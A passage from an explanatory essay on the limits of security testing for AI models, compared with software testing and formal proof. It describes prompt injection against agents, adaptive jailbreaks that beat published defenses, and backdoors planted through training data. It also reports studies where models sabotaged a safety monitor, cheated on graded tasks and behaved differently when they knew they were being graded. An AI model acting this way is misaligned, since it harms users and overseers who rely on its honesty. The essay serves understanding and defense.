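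The first two figures are reliable because someone found the jailbreaks at those prices. The third is less certain. A search that needs $4,700 on average has about a 5% chance of finding nothing after $14,200, so the typical cost could be well below the amount spent. The third figure also applies only to these techniques, and an expert with a new idea might spend much less. FAR.AI called its own standard a floor and said that passing it does not make a model secure.

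Estimates of what it costs to break a system also go out of date when attackers improve. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, to test how well AI models can hack. A security firm helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to break in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but in December AISI announced that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had succeeded in all 12 of its attempts.

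The median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). If an owner had tested this network only with GPT-5.6 Sol, they would have correctly found that the model could not break in, but they would have had no protection against the next model. The models also benefited from a mistake in the network's router settings, which neither the builders nor the reviewers had noticed. It let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to get to.

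The $168 is not the price of breaking into a real company. AISI had disabled the models' own safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and one of Windows's protections was off for technical reasons. The simulated network also lacked the cloud services most companies use and the accumulated old systems that often make real networks easier to attack.

### Who runs the tests, and what counts as passing

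Developers can sensibly treat an inconclusive test as a reason for caution. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. But those safeguards also have to withstand attackers, and in July Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) wrote that people could consistently circumvent the safeguards on models with dangerous biological and chemical skills.

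In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside assessors. Assessors who have inside access can avoid the waste that Schneier complained of in tests of finished products, and they have less reason than the developer to design a test that the model will pass. They can also insist on proper reporting. Kaur examined nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

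Even exact numbers can mislead if the units differ. Anthropic reported that four of 328 test prompts had led its older model Claude 2 to give a response worse than a fixed refusal. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were worse than the refusal. That figure mattered most to users, who receive single responses. Developers have begun to agree on some measures. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, has published a first common method for rating the severity of jailbreaks of a model's cybersecurity safeguards.

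Bills before the US Congress in 2026 would make evaluations part of the law on advanced AI. Such a law must specify how much evidence is enough, and Kaur shows how to calculate it. Suppose a regulator thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one, and initially considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The regulator should approve the model only after a clean result that shifts the odds toward safe by a factor of 100. That takes 915 independent prompts if the worrying harm rate is 1%, 9,204 if it is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%. If the law requires a clean test without specifying a rate, a developer could stop after 915 prompts.

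## Why are AI models harder to test for security than ordinary programs?

A regulator who asks for 9,204 harmless answers from an AI model still has to decide which requests to send and which answers count as harmful. Testers of ordinary programs can use a specification and the source code to help make such decisions. A language model, the kind of AI model behind chatbots, has neither in the usual sense. Its behavior comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model's output is close to what the developer wants. A tester can look at every weight and still not know how the model will answer a particular request.

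### Any text is a valid input

The H.264 standard defines which files are valid videos and which picture a decoder should produce from each. FFmpeg's developers could therefore fix their decoder easily by rejecting a slice number that real videos don't use. Developers of language models also write down rules, but in ordinary language, so somebody has to judge whether each answer follows them. People can reasonably disagree, for example, about whether a scene in a crime novel includes too much harmful detail.

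Testers who need thousands of judgments often use a second AI model as the test oracle. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) built an automated jailbreak test of this kind in *AVISE*, and all nine models they tested were vulnerable to some degree. Their judge was right 92% of the time, which is accurate enough to expose a weak model but not to measure rare failures. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 requests, 10,000 answers will include about ten harmful ones, but a judge with an 8% error rate will misjudge about 800.

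Choosing which requests to test is harder still, because a chatbot has to accept any text, including misspellings, poems and mixtures of languages. Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible messages of 100 tokens, compared with about $10^{38}$ possible inputs to a program that takes two 64-bit numbers. Most of these messages are gibberish, but a model still has to respond to them.

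Dijkstra argued that when a program has too many possible inputs to test them all, we should reason from its structure. But nobody knows how to divide all possible texts into classes that a language model is sure to treat alike. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) points out that small changes in wording can cause large, unpredictable changes in a model's behavior. If a model refuses a request, that is therefore only weak evidence that it will refuse the same request worded differently.

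### No boundary between instructions and data

Many security flaws come from a program treating data as instructions. Suppose a website asks for your name and pastes it into a command for its database. An attacker can type part of a command into the name box, and the database will run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this attack, called SQL injection, by sending the command and the name to the database separately. The database then never runs the name as a command, whatever the name contains. A reviewer can check the defense by confirming that the program always sends the two separately, without trying any names.

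Prompt injection looks similar but has no such defense. An attacker places text in material an AI system reads, and the system follows it as an instruction. For example, a recruiter might use a language model to score job applications, and a candidate might hide a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him. The model receives the developer's instructions and the CV as one text.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that prompt injection may never be fully fixed. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark untrusted text, such as a CV, as data, train the model to give priority to their instructions, or scan for suspicious text. These measures make an attack less likely to work, but they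 try to add a distinction that the model itself doesn't make. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, because an attacker can reword them in endless ways.

His argument is about how current models work, and he presents it as a good chance, not a certainty. It doesn't rule out a different kind of model or a safer system built around a model. But if he is right, testers of current models can't rely on the check that made SQL injection manageable, which is confirming that a program keeps instructions separate from data. They can only try injections one after another.

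He also expects attacks on language models to follow the same pattern as SQL injection. Researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after databases had become a core part of many websites with little protection. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software.

### The same question, a different answer

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. Lempinen and colleagues concluded that running a security test once is not enough. If a request gets a harmful answer once in 500 tries, a tester who sends it once will almost certainly see a refusal. If 2,000 users send it, there is a 98% chance that at least one will get the harmful answer.

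This randomness also lets testers measure how likely a test request is to cause a failure, even if it never causes one during the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these measurements to predict how a model that behaves well throughout a small beta test will behave when it receives billions of requests.

A request's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces the unwanted behavior. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, so a tester can find the chance of a particular harmful answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without waiting for the model to produce it. A request that the model seems always to refuse may have a one-in-a-million chance of producing that answer.

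The forecast depends on the riskiest requests. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that people also use to predict rare floods, suggests that the highest score among $n$ requests should grow roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of $n$:

$$\psi_{\max}(n) \approx \alpha + \beta \log n$$

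The tester fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the ten highest scores in a small test, then extends the line. Suppose the riskiest request in a hundred has an elicitation probability of $10^{-6}$, and the riskiest in a thousand has $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, and on the extended line it shrinks by the same factor of 1.5 with every further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 should then succeed about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60.

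Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how risky the riskiest request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it makes a model look safer than it is. A simpler statistical method was too low 72% of the time.

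This improves on the rule of three, which uses only the fact that nothing went wrong. But the method assumes that future requests will resemble the test requests. Those were attempts at misuse, so the method accounts for malicious users, but it assumes they won't change their approach after seeing what the model does. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers may. The largest deployments they simulated were also far smaller than the billions of requests that popular models receive, so a developer would have to extrapolate well beyond the range they checked.

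*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the same branch of statistics to 309 harmful requests with 25 paraphrases each, or 7,725 requests in total. It uses 30% of them to reliably forecast the worst results among the rest. This is an easier task, because the remaining requests came from the same source and were only a little more than twice as numerous as those used to make the forecast.

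### Repairs without a line to repair

OpenBSD's developers fixed their TCP flaw with three lines of code, and anyone who understands the program can read them and see why the attack no longer works. A jailbreak doesn't reveal a faulty line to fix. The developer can train the model further on examples of the attack paired with refusals, or add a filter that blocks suspicious requests or answers.

The implement-test-fix cycle works less well for language models at every stage. A language model isn't made of small routines that programmers can test separately. Further training to fix one answer can change weights that the model uses for everything, so it may alter other answers that seem unrelated.

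Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how, in 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code. The model also began to behave worse in ways unrelated to code, for instance by suggesting that a bored user try taking random expired medications. Repairing a model by training it on good examples may have equally broad effects. This could help the developer, which is why some AI safety researchers welcomed the result. But a developer who can't predict how far a change will spread has to test the whole model again.

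It is also unclear how much a repair to an AI model covers. The change to FFmpeg works for every video with the forbidden slice number. But a model trained to refuse 1,000 known jailbreaks may have learned something general about jailbreaks, or only to refuse those 1,000 and others like them. The developer can't determine which by testing the model on similar jailbreaks.

### Defenses that fell to attackers who knew them

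Researchers have struggled with this problem in image classifiers for over a decade. A classifier that correctly labels a photo may mislabel it after changes too small for a person to notice. The altered photo is called an adversarial example. Attackers usually find one by calculating the gradient of the classifier's error, which shows how to change each pixel to increase that error fastest.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. Their designers claimed that the defenses worked even against attackers who knew everything about the classifier. Seven relied, by design or by accident, on making the gradient useless, which stopped the usual attack but did not remove the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues adjusted their attacks to each defense and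 broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Accuracy on attacked images fell to zero for four of them.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a test is faulty. An attack that may change an image without limit should always succeed, since it could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog. If it still fails, the attack is broken, and its failures are not evidence that the defense works. Another sign is that random changes succeed where the sophisticated attack fails. Like Kaur's reference systems, these checks show whether the testers could have detected a weakness.

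One of the two remaining defenses was adversarial training, in which developers generate new attacks throughout training and teach the classifier to resist them. The resulting classifier was 47% accurate under attack on a standard set of small images. That is much worse than an undefended classifier does on ordinary images, but Athalye and colleagues found that the defense performed as well as its designers had claimed.

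Designers learned from this and began testing their defenses against adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defense. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke all thirteen new defenses they studied, in most cases reducing accuracy to that of an undefended classifier. Many designers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without properly adapting it. No single attack would have worked on all thirteen, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that a person has to tailor the attack each time.

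The thirteen defenses were chosen for variety, so the result isn't an estimate of how many defenses fail. But it is strong evidence that designers are poor judges of their own work even when they try to attack it, as Schneier had said about ciphers. The problem is still unsolved. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training remains effective in tests but is hard to use on large models, protects only against the kind of change used in training, and makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images.

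### Twelve defenses for language models

When researchers turned to jailbreaks and prompt injection, many went back to testing defenses against fixed lists of old attacks. Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses, most of which had reportedly stopped almost all attacks. They attacked each one with adaptive methods, which use every failure to improve the next attempt, and held an online competition for more than 500 human attackers. Most of the defenses failed against more than 90% of the adaptive attacks.

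| Type of defense | How it is meant to work | Results of adaptive automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Better instructions (3 defenses) | Tell the model more clearly what to obey or refuse | Over 95% succeeded against all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | Teach the model to resist examples of attacks | 96% and 100% succeeded against two, and every case tried against the third |
| Filters (4) | Use a separate model to detect attacks | Over 90% succeeded against three, 71% against the fourth |
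| Secret checks (2) | Run a hidden test that an injected instruction should disturb | 95% succeeded against one when the attacker knew the design; attackers got past the other in every case |

Training a model on known attacks is the closest equivalent of finding and fixing bugs, but it worked no better than the other defenses. One such defense let through only 2% of the attacks in a standard test with a fixed set of attacks, but 96% of adaptive attacks succeeded against it. The standard test measured resistance to the kinds of attack its designers expected.

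People were still better attackers than automated search in October 2025. In a comparison on some of the scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% of them, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. Nasr and colleagues warned against trusting automated judges, which are AI models open to the same kinds of attack, and checked the successful attacks by hand.

These results show that near-zero success rates on a fixed list of attacks were almost worthless as evidence of security. Nasr and colleagues say that a defense's designers should try as hard as they can to break it, and that even if they fail, this would not prove it secure. The results don't show how much protection the defenses give in ordinary use. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would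 take. They thought filters were still useful against unskilled attackers. Filters also differ greatly in quality, and the Constitutional Classifiers withstood thousands of hours of expert attack.

### Behavior that tests don't trigger

A model can also have a fault that appears only when its input contains a particular trigger. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues planted such faults in language models and found that they could survive standard safety training. In some cases the training only taught the models to recognize the trigger better. Unlike the undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues, these faults came with no proof that testers couldn't find them.

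Testers can sometimes detect sabotage by an AI model. In January 2026 Anthropic reported on audits of models it had trained to sabotage the company's work. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model instead disabled the monitor's detection of misaligned behavior. Another model's written reasoning mentioned a hidden goal of sabotaging the company. But this sabotage was blatant, which Anthropic named as the main limitation of the work. An audit that catches blatant sabotage may miss a model that deliberately does its work slightly worse than it could.

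Checking the training data can fail to prevent hidden behavior. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this at Anthropic by having a Claude model act as the attacker. Claude had to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to the one Anthropic uses but make a small research model misaligned, meaning that the model would act against its developer's intentions. Claude could practice against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behavior in fiction and role-play.

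The experiment favored the attacker, since an outsider normally couldn't practice against a company's own monitor. The monitor is also only one of several defenses. Even so, Claude found examples that the monitor classified as harmless. Anthropic can use them to improve the monitor, but it still wouldn't know what else the monitor misses.

Even a perfect check of each dataset might not be enough, because data can have a different effect when combined. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for users who gave their name as Michael. The lists contained no German. Previous work had shown that a model can pick up traits from such unrelated output if it starts as an identical copy of the model that produced the output. But a copy trained only on these lists never answered in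 German.

Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 ordinary lists, which the original model had written for users with other names or no name. Adding this harmless data created a backdoor, and the model trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a message mentioned Michael and never otherwise.

They explain this with a simple model of what training learns. Suppose the tendency to show a trait, such as answering in German, depends on the task and on the trigger:

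$$\text{trait} = a \times \text{task} + b \times \text{trigger}$$

The trait, producing German, equals $a \cdot \text{task} + b \cdot \text{trigger}$, where task is 1 when the user wants a list of numbers and trigger is 1 when the user is Michael. Both are always 1 in the 5,000 suspect lists, so training on them can establish only that $a + b = 1$. Training tends to attribute the trait to the task, so ordinary conversation is unaffected. The harmless lists have the task without the trigger or the trait, so they force $a$ to be 0. Then $b$ must be 1, and the name Michael alone is enough to produce German.

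The pattern also appeared with a more worrying trait, misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating, each with a prompt that asked for it. Developers sometimes do this so that the model learns to cheat only on request. Trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers under that prompt 6.7% of the time, about as often as before training. When the training data also included harmless examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate under the ordinary prompt didn't change, so a tester who used only that prompt would have missed the increase.

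These were small models, and the effect needed a trigger, a minimum number of suspect examples and harmless data of a similar kind. It isn't known how often training data meets these conditions by accident. But the finding undermines the obvious test of training a model on a suspicious dataset by itself to see whether anything goes wrong. A dataset can pass that test and still cause the effect once harmless data is added, just as McCullough's two systems failed when combined even though each had passed separately.

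### Models that can tell when they are being tested

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars had software that could detect an emissions test and reduce pollution during the test. Engineers had to write that software, but a language model can come to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Test requests often look different from real ones, and training may teach the model to respond to the difference.

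Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in tests. They warned that developers could therefore miss dangerous capabilities before release. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help. If a model behaves well whenever a request looks like a test, a million passed tests can show that it rarely fails in tests, but not how often it fails elsewhere.

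An experiment from August 2026 shows that a test can also make a model behave worse. According to Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. Many were faulty or impossible, so the model often did best by cheating, and it learned to cheat and hack. When nothing suggested it was being graded, it behaved no worse than the normal model and refused to help with a terrorist plot. But when the researchers told it that it would be graded and put a visible grader in its environment, they could get it to do what it had refused.

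A model whose behavior depends on signs that it is being graded could pass one safety test and fail another that asked for the same thing. Both results would be correct, but neither would show how the model behaves in general. Testers could try each request with and without such signs, but that works only for signs they have thought of. An attacker could also produce the bad behavior on purpose by telling the model that it is being graded.

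### Every tool and document is an interface

An AI agent is a model connected to tools that let it act, for instance by searching files, running programs or sending e-mail. A jailbreak requires a user who wants the model to misbehave, but anyone who can get an agent to read their text can attack it, and the user may be the victim. The attacker can put this text, called a prompt injection, in web pages, incoming messages or the results that tools return.

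The recruiter's model can at worst give a bad candidate a good score when all it does is score CVs. If it can also open personnel files and send e-mail, hidden text in a CV might get it to mail those files to a stranger, even though neither tool has a bug. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because it uses its authority on behalf of somebody who has none. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises developers to assume the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

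Some of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke were meant for agents. Three of these had let through only about 1% or 2% of the fixed injection attempts in a standard test of simulated agents, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. Attackers in such tests try to make the agent take an action, such as changing a file or sending a message, so they can cause damage even if the model never writes a harmful sentence.

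Testing an agent also takes more than testing its model. An agent that uses one of 20 tools at each of ten steps can follow about ten trillion different sequences, not counting the different inputs it can give each tool. Owners can add tools after testing, and the earlier results don't cover them. The documents an agent reads change even faster, and outsiders write many of them.

David C concludes that owners should plan for successful injections, and that a language model may be a poor fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. Attackers will probably need several attempts to get an injection right, so he recommends logging the agent's tool calls. A series of failed calls may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it.

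## Can proof or careful design give the assurance that testing cannot?

Logging an agent's tool calls may reveal an attack, but neither logging nor testing can rule one out. Dijkstra thought the solution was to reason from a program's structure instead of sampling its behavior. Formal verification takes this approach. People write down precisely what a program or design must do, prove mathematically that it does so, and use a program called a proof checker to confirm every step. The proof covers all inputs at once, but it shows only that the specification is met, and only if the assumptions hold.

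### How a proof covers every input

*seL4* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2010) illustrates this with a fragment of C code that divides $x$ by $y$ if $x$ is less than $y$, and otherwise divides $y$ by $x$. Tests with $x=4$, $y=2$ and with $x=8$, $y=16$ together run every line and take both branches without error. But the fragment divides by zero when $x=0$ and $y=-1$, or when $x=-1$ and $y=0$.

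To prove the fragment safe, you have to show that neither divisor can be zero. At the first division, you know only that $x<y$, which allows $y=0$ when $x$ is negative. The proof fails there, which exposes the bug. If the programmer makes the fragment reject zeros, you can prove this step for every remaining pair of numbers without running the program.

The fragment has another bug, which Klein and colleagues don't mention. On most computers these numbers have 32 bits and range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. Dividing the lowest by −1 should give 2,147,483,648, which is too large to fit, and the C standard doesn't define what happens in that case. Only two of the 18 billion billion possible pairs cause this, so random testing would practically never find it, and a person who remembers to check for zero may well forget to check for this. A proof checker that applies the rules of C would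 reject any proof that skipped this case.

### A kernel with a proof

Klein and colleagues did the same for seL4, a working operating-system kernel. A kernel has full control of the hardware, so a single bug in it can do unlimited damage. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, which is written directly for the processor. By 2009 the team had proved that 7,500 of the C lines do only what a written specification allows, whatever programs run on top of the kernel, including malicious ones. The proof is 200,000 lines long.

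Designing and writing the kernel took about two and a half person-years, and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into general tools and libraries. The team estimated that a second kernel would take eight person-years, including the proof. That is twice the estimated effort of developing a kernel in the ordinary way, with no assurance.

While proving that the C code matched a detailed specification, the team also found 160 bugs. Testing, early use and automatic analysis of the code had caught only 16 of them. Many of the 160 could have crashed the kernel or created a vulnerability. The comparison may slightly understate what testing can find, since developers who know a proof is coming have less reason to test thoroughly.

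Later proofs showed that the specification enforces isolation. Without permission, a program can't change another program's data, learn its information or interfere with its access to resources. For some processors, the team also proved that the compiled machine code matches the C code, so users of those versions don't have to trust the compiler.

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, while every kind of unverified code in the kernel has had some. A defect here means a departure from the specification, so a bad decision in the specification wouldn't count. The developers still run hundreds of tests on each change, partly to check that the specification describes what they wanted.

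seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the places where a flaw could still be. The proofs take for granted that the assembly code and the 1,200 lines that start the kernel are correct, that the hardware works as the model describes, and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The owner also has to set the system up properly, because the proofs can't separate two programs that have permission to write to each other's memory. The confidentiality proof also assumes that the model includes every channel through which information can leak, which the project says is not the case. For example, it doesn't cover timing, so it could miss a leak like the PIN lock's.

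### Testing programs that have proofs

Random testing of C compilers has provided an unusually good test of proof. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results, so they didn't need to know the correct output in advance. Over three years they reported more than 325 new bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

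One of the compilers was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in the part that first processes the source code, which the proof didn't cover. In two other cases, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, because the formal description of the processor left out the limit. But six years of processor time turned up no bugs in the middle stages, which make the program faster and which the proof does cover. This is strong evidence that the proof kept bugs out, because the same testers using Csmith had found bugs in the middle stages of all the other compilers.

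In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each coordinates copies of data or of a service on several computers, using protocols that are notoriously hard to get right. In more than eight months, the researchers found no bugs in the proved protocols but 16 elsewhere.

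| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi expected a whole request to arrive in one piece, and crashed if it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's tools could accept an incorrect program |
| Specification or its test case | 2 | IronFleet's specification didn't require a repeated request to take effect only once |

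One of Verdi's bugs resembled SQL injection. A client could put a line break and a second command inside the name of the item it was requesting, and the server would carry out that command too. Most of these bugs were in interface code, which was typically only a few hundred lines long. A testing tool aimed at such code detected 13 of the 16 bugs. Three prototypes are a small sample, but the result suggests that a proof can make testing more useful by showing testers where to look.

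### Attack the assumptions

In his June 1999 talk, Schneier said that a proof consists of assumptions and logical steps, and that if the logic is valid, he attacks the assumptions. One of his examples was the one-time pad, a cipher that combines a message with a random string of the same length. It is provably unbreakable if nobody uses a string twice. The Soviet Union reused some of its strings, which let American codebreakers in the Venona project read the messages.

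Wi-Fi had a similar weakness. In 2017, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* by Vanhoef and Piessens showed how to break WPA2, the protocol that protected nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks, although researchers had proved part of it secure. When a phone joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the router to agree on a key. After the third message, the phone installs the key and sets a counter to zero. It then encrypts each packet with a string computed from the key and the counter, so no string repeats as long as the counter keeps rising.

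If the router doesn't receive the fourth message, it sends the third one again. An attacker within range can block the fourth message, so that the phone gets the third one twice, installs the same key again and resets its counter. The next packets reuse earlier strings. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are two packets and $K$ is the string that encrypts both, the attacker can combine the encrypted packets, $C_1$ and $C_2$, to cancel it:

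$$C_1 \oplus C_2 = (P_1 \oplus K) \oplus (P_2 \oplus K) = P_1 \oplus P_2$$

An attacker who can guess one packet can then read the other.

In 2005, researchers published proofs that the exchange keeps the key secret and that outsiders can't forge its messages. Both properties held during the attack. But the proofs didn't model when the phone installs the key, and nobody had proved that the exchange and the encryption were secure together. McCullough had found the same kind of gap between secure systems. Vanhoef noticed the problem while rereading OpenBSD's Wi-Fi code and wondering what would happen if a program called one function twice.

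The first repairs relied on informal arguments, and in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens bypassed those repairs. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11’s WPA2* (2020), Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger built the first model detailed enough to reproduce the attack. They proved that certain later repairs prevent it and a much larger class of attacks. Their proof covers only the design, so a router maker can still make programming mistakes when implementing it.

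Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in January 2018, undermined an assumption behind many proofs about programs. To save time, processors predict which way a program will branch and start running that branch early. Suppose a program checks that a requested position is inside a list before reading it. An attacker makes many valid requests, so that the processor predicts the check will pass, and then requests a position far outside the list. Before the check finishes, the processor reads the secret stored there and uses it to choose another item to fetch. It discards the result when the check fails, but the item stays in the cache, a small, fast memory. By timing later reads, the attacker can tell which item the processor fetched and work out the secret.

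A proof that this program never reads outside the list can be valid, because the read that Spectre exploits never happens under the official rules for the processor's instructions. But a proof that relies on those rules alone cannot show that the program keeps its secrets from a Spectre attack.

*System Evaluation and Assurance* quotes the cryptographer Lars Knudsen: "If it's provably secure, it probably isn't." This is a fair warning about cryptographic protocols, since attackers have broken many that had been proved secure. But it is too harsh on seL4 and CompCert, whose proved parts have held up for years under heavy use or testing.

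### When a hard problem turns out to be easier

Proofs in cryptography also assume that certain problems are hard. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (Bernstein and Lange, 2012) describes the usual pattern. A theorem shows that breaking a complicated scheme is about as hard as breaking a simpler one, such as the cipher AES, and cryptographers then conjecture that no attack on the simpler scheme is better than the best known attack. So the proof's assurance depends on many skilled people having failed to find a better attack, which is the same kind of evidence as a test that finds no flaws.

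In October 2026, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous assumption about computational hardness that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting $n$ yes-or-no variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve up to three of them. Trying every setting takes $2^n$ steps. The hypothesis was that any algorithm needs at least about $2^{\delta n}$ steps in the worst case, for some fixed $\delta$ above zero.

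OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm that needs only $2^{o(n)}$ steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than $n$. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the machine-checked version of OpenAI's proof establishes a slightly slower algorithm than the paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic estimated that over 800 papers had relied on the hypothesis, according to GeekWeek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*.

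Any claim that a task must be slow because the hypothesis is true has now lost its support, including some security claims. In 2017, for example, Marshall Ball and colleagues designed puzzles that let a computer prove it has done a certain amount of work. They based some of these on a problem whose difficulty followed from a stronger version of the hypothesis. That problem may still be hard, but there is now less reason to think so.

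The encryption that protects web traffic doesn't rest on the hypothesis. An attacker could restate the task of breaking it as a 3-SAT problem. But a 2,048-bit RSA key is the product of two secret 1,024-bit primes, and expressing their multiplication in 3-SAT the usual way takes millions of variables. The best known factoring method needs about $2^{112}$ steps, so the new algorithm would be faster only if its exponent stayed below 112 with millions of variables. The refutation gives no reason to expect this. Twyman reports second-hand in *Another AI Breakthrough* that OpenAI checked that the result doesn't break existing encryption.

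The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis also doesn't settle whether P equals NP, as Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* points out. It therefore doesn't change the significance of Gong and Qian's finding that connecting systems securely is NP-complete. The undetectable backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues rest on other assumptions.

A discovery three months earlier came closer to practical cryptography. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to resist quantum computers. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the attack still takes exponential time, but it roughly halves HAWK's bits of security. Going from 128 bits to 64, for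 example, would mean an attack needs about 18 billion billion times less computation. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work on the related scheme Falcon, which relies on a different hard problem.

### Keep the trusted part small

seL4 combines the careful design and review before testing that Kent defended with the small, fully analyzable core that James Anderson recommended. Its device drivers run as ordinary programs outside the kernel, with only the permissions that the owner gives them. Suppose a phone ran FFmpeg on seL4, with permission only to read a video file and draw on the screen. An attacker who took over the decoder through some flaw could show false pictures, but he couldn't reach the user's messages if the proofs' assumptions held. This would be true of flaws that nobody had found yet, which is the kind of assurance that testing can't give.

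Isolation also makes the complexity trap less serious. Dividing a system into modules leaves far fewer combinations to review, but only if the modules are independent. A proof of isolation shows that they are, except where the owner lets them communicate.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, had a red team test this approach on an unmanned helicopter in 2015. The attackers started with control of one part of its computer system and had six weeks, but they failed to reach the parts that mattered for flight. In this case, the design also gave a reason to expect the attack to fail.

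The approach is hard to apply to large systems. *System Evaluation and Assurance* says that the highest levels of official evaluation, which require formal methods, are limited to small, simple products such as encryption devices for communication lines. Changes also take a lot of work to verify. One addition to seL4 affected less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify again, because it broke assumptions used in the rest of the proof. Isolation also can't stop a program from misusing the permissions it needs to do its job.

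### Rules outside the model

An AI agent often needs broad permissions to be useful, so isolation alone doesn't protect it against prompt injection. In 2025 Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described CaMeL, a system that combines isolation with controls on how data moves between tools.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address is in the meeting notes, but somebody has hidden an instruction there to send files to a stranger. CaMeL handles the request with two models and some ordinary software:

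1. The first model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program that finds the notes, extracts the address and the name of the document, fetches the document and sends it.
2. The second model reads the notes and fills in the address and the name. It can't use any tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it.
4. Before sending the document, the software applies a rule that a person wrote, such as that a document may go only to people who can already read it. If the rule isn't met, it asks the user.

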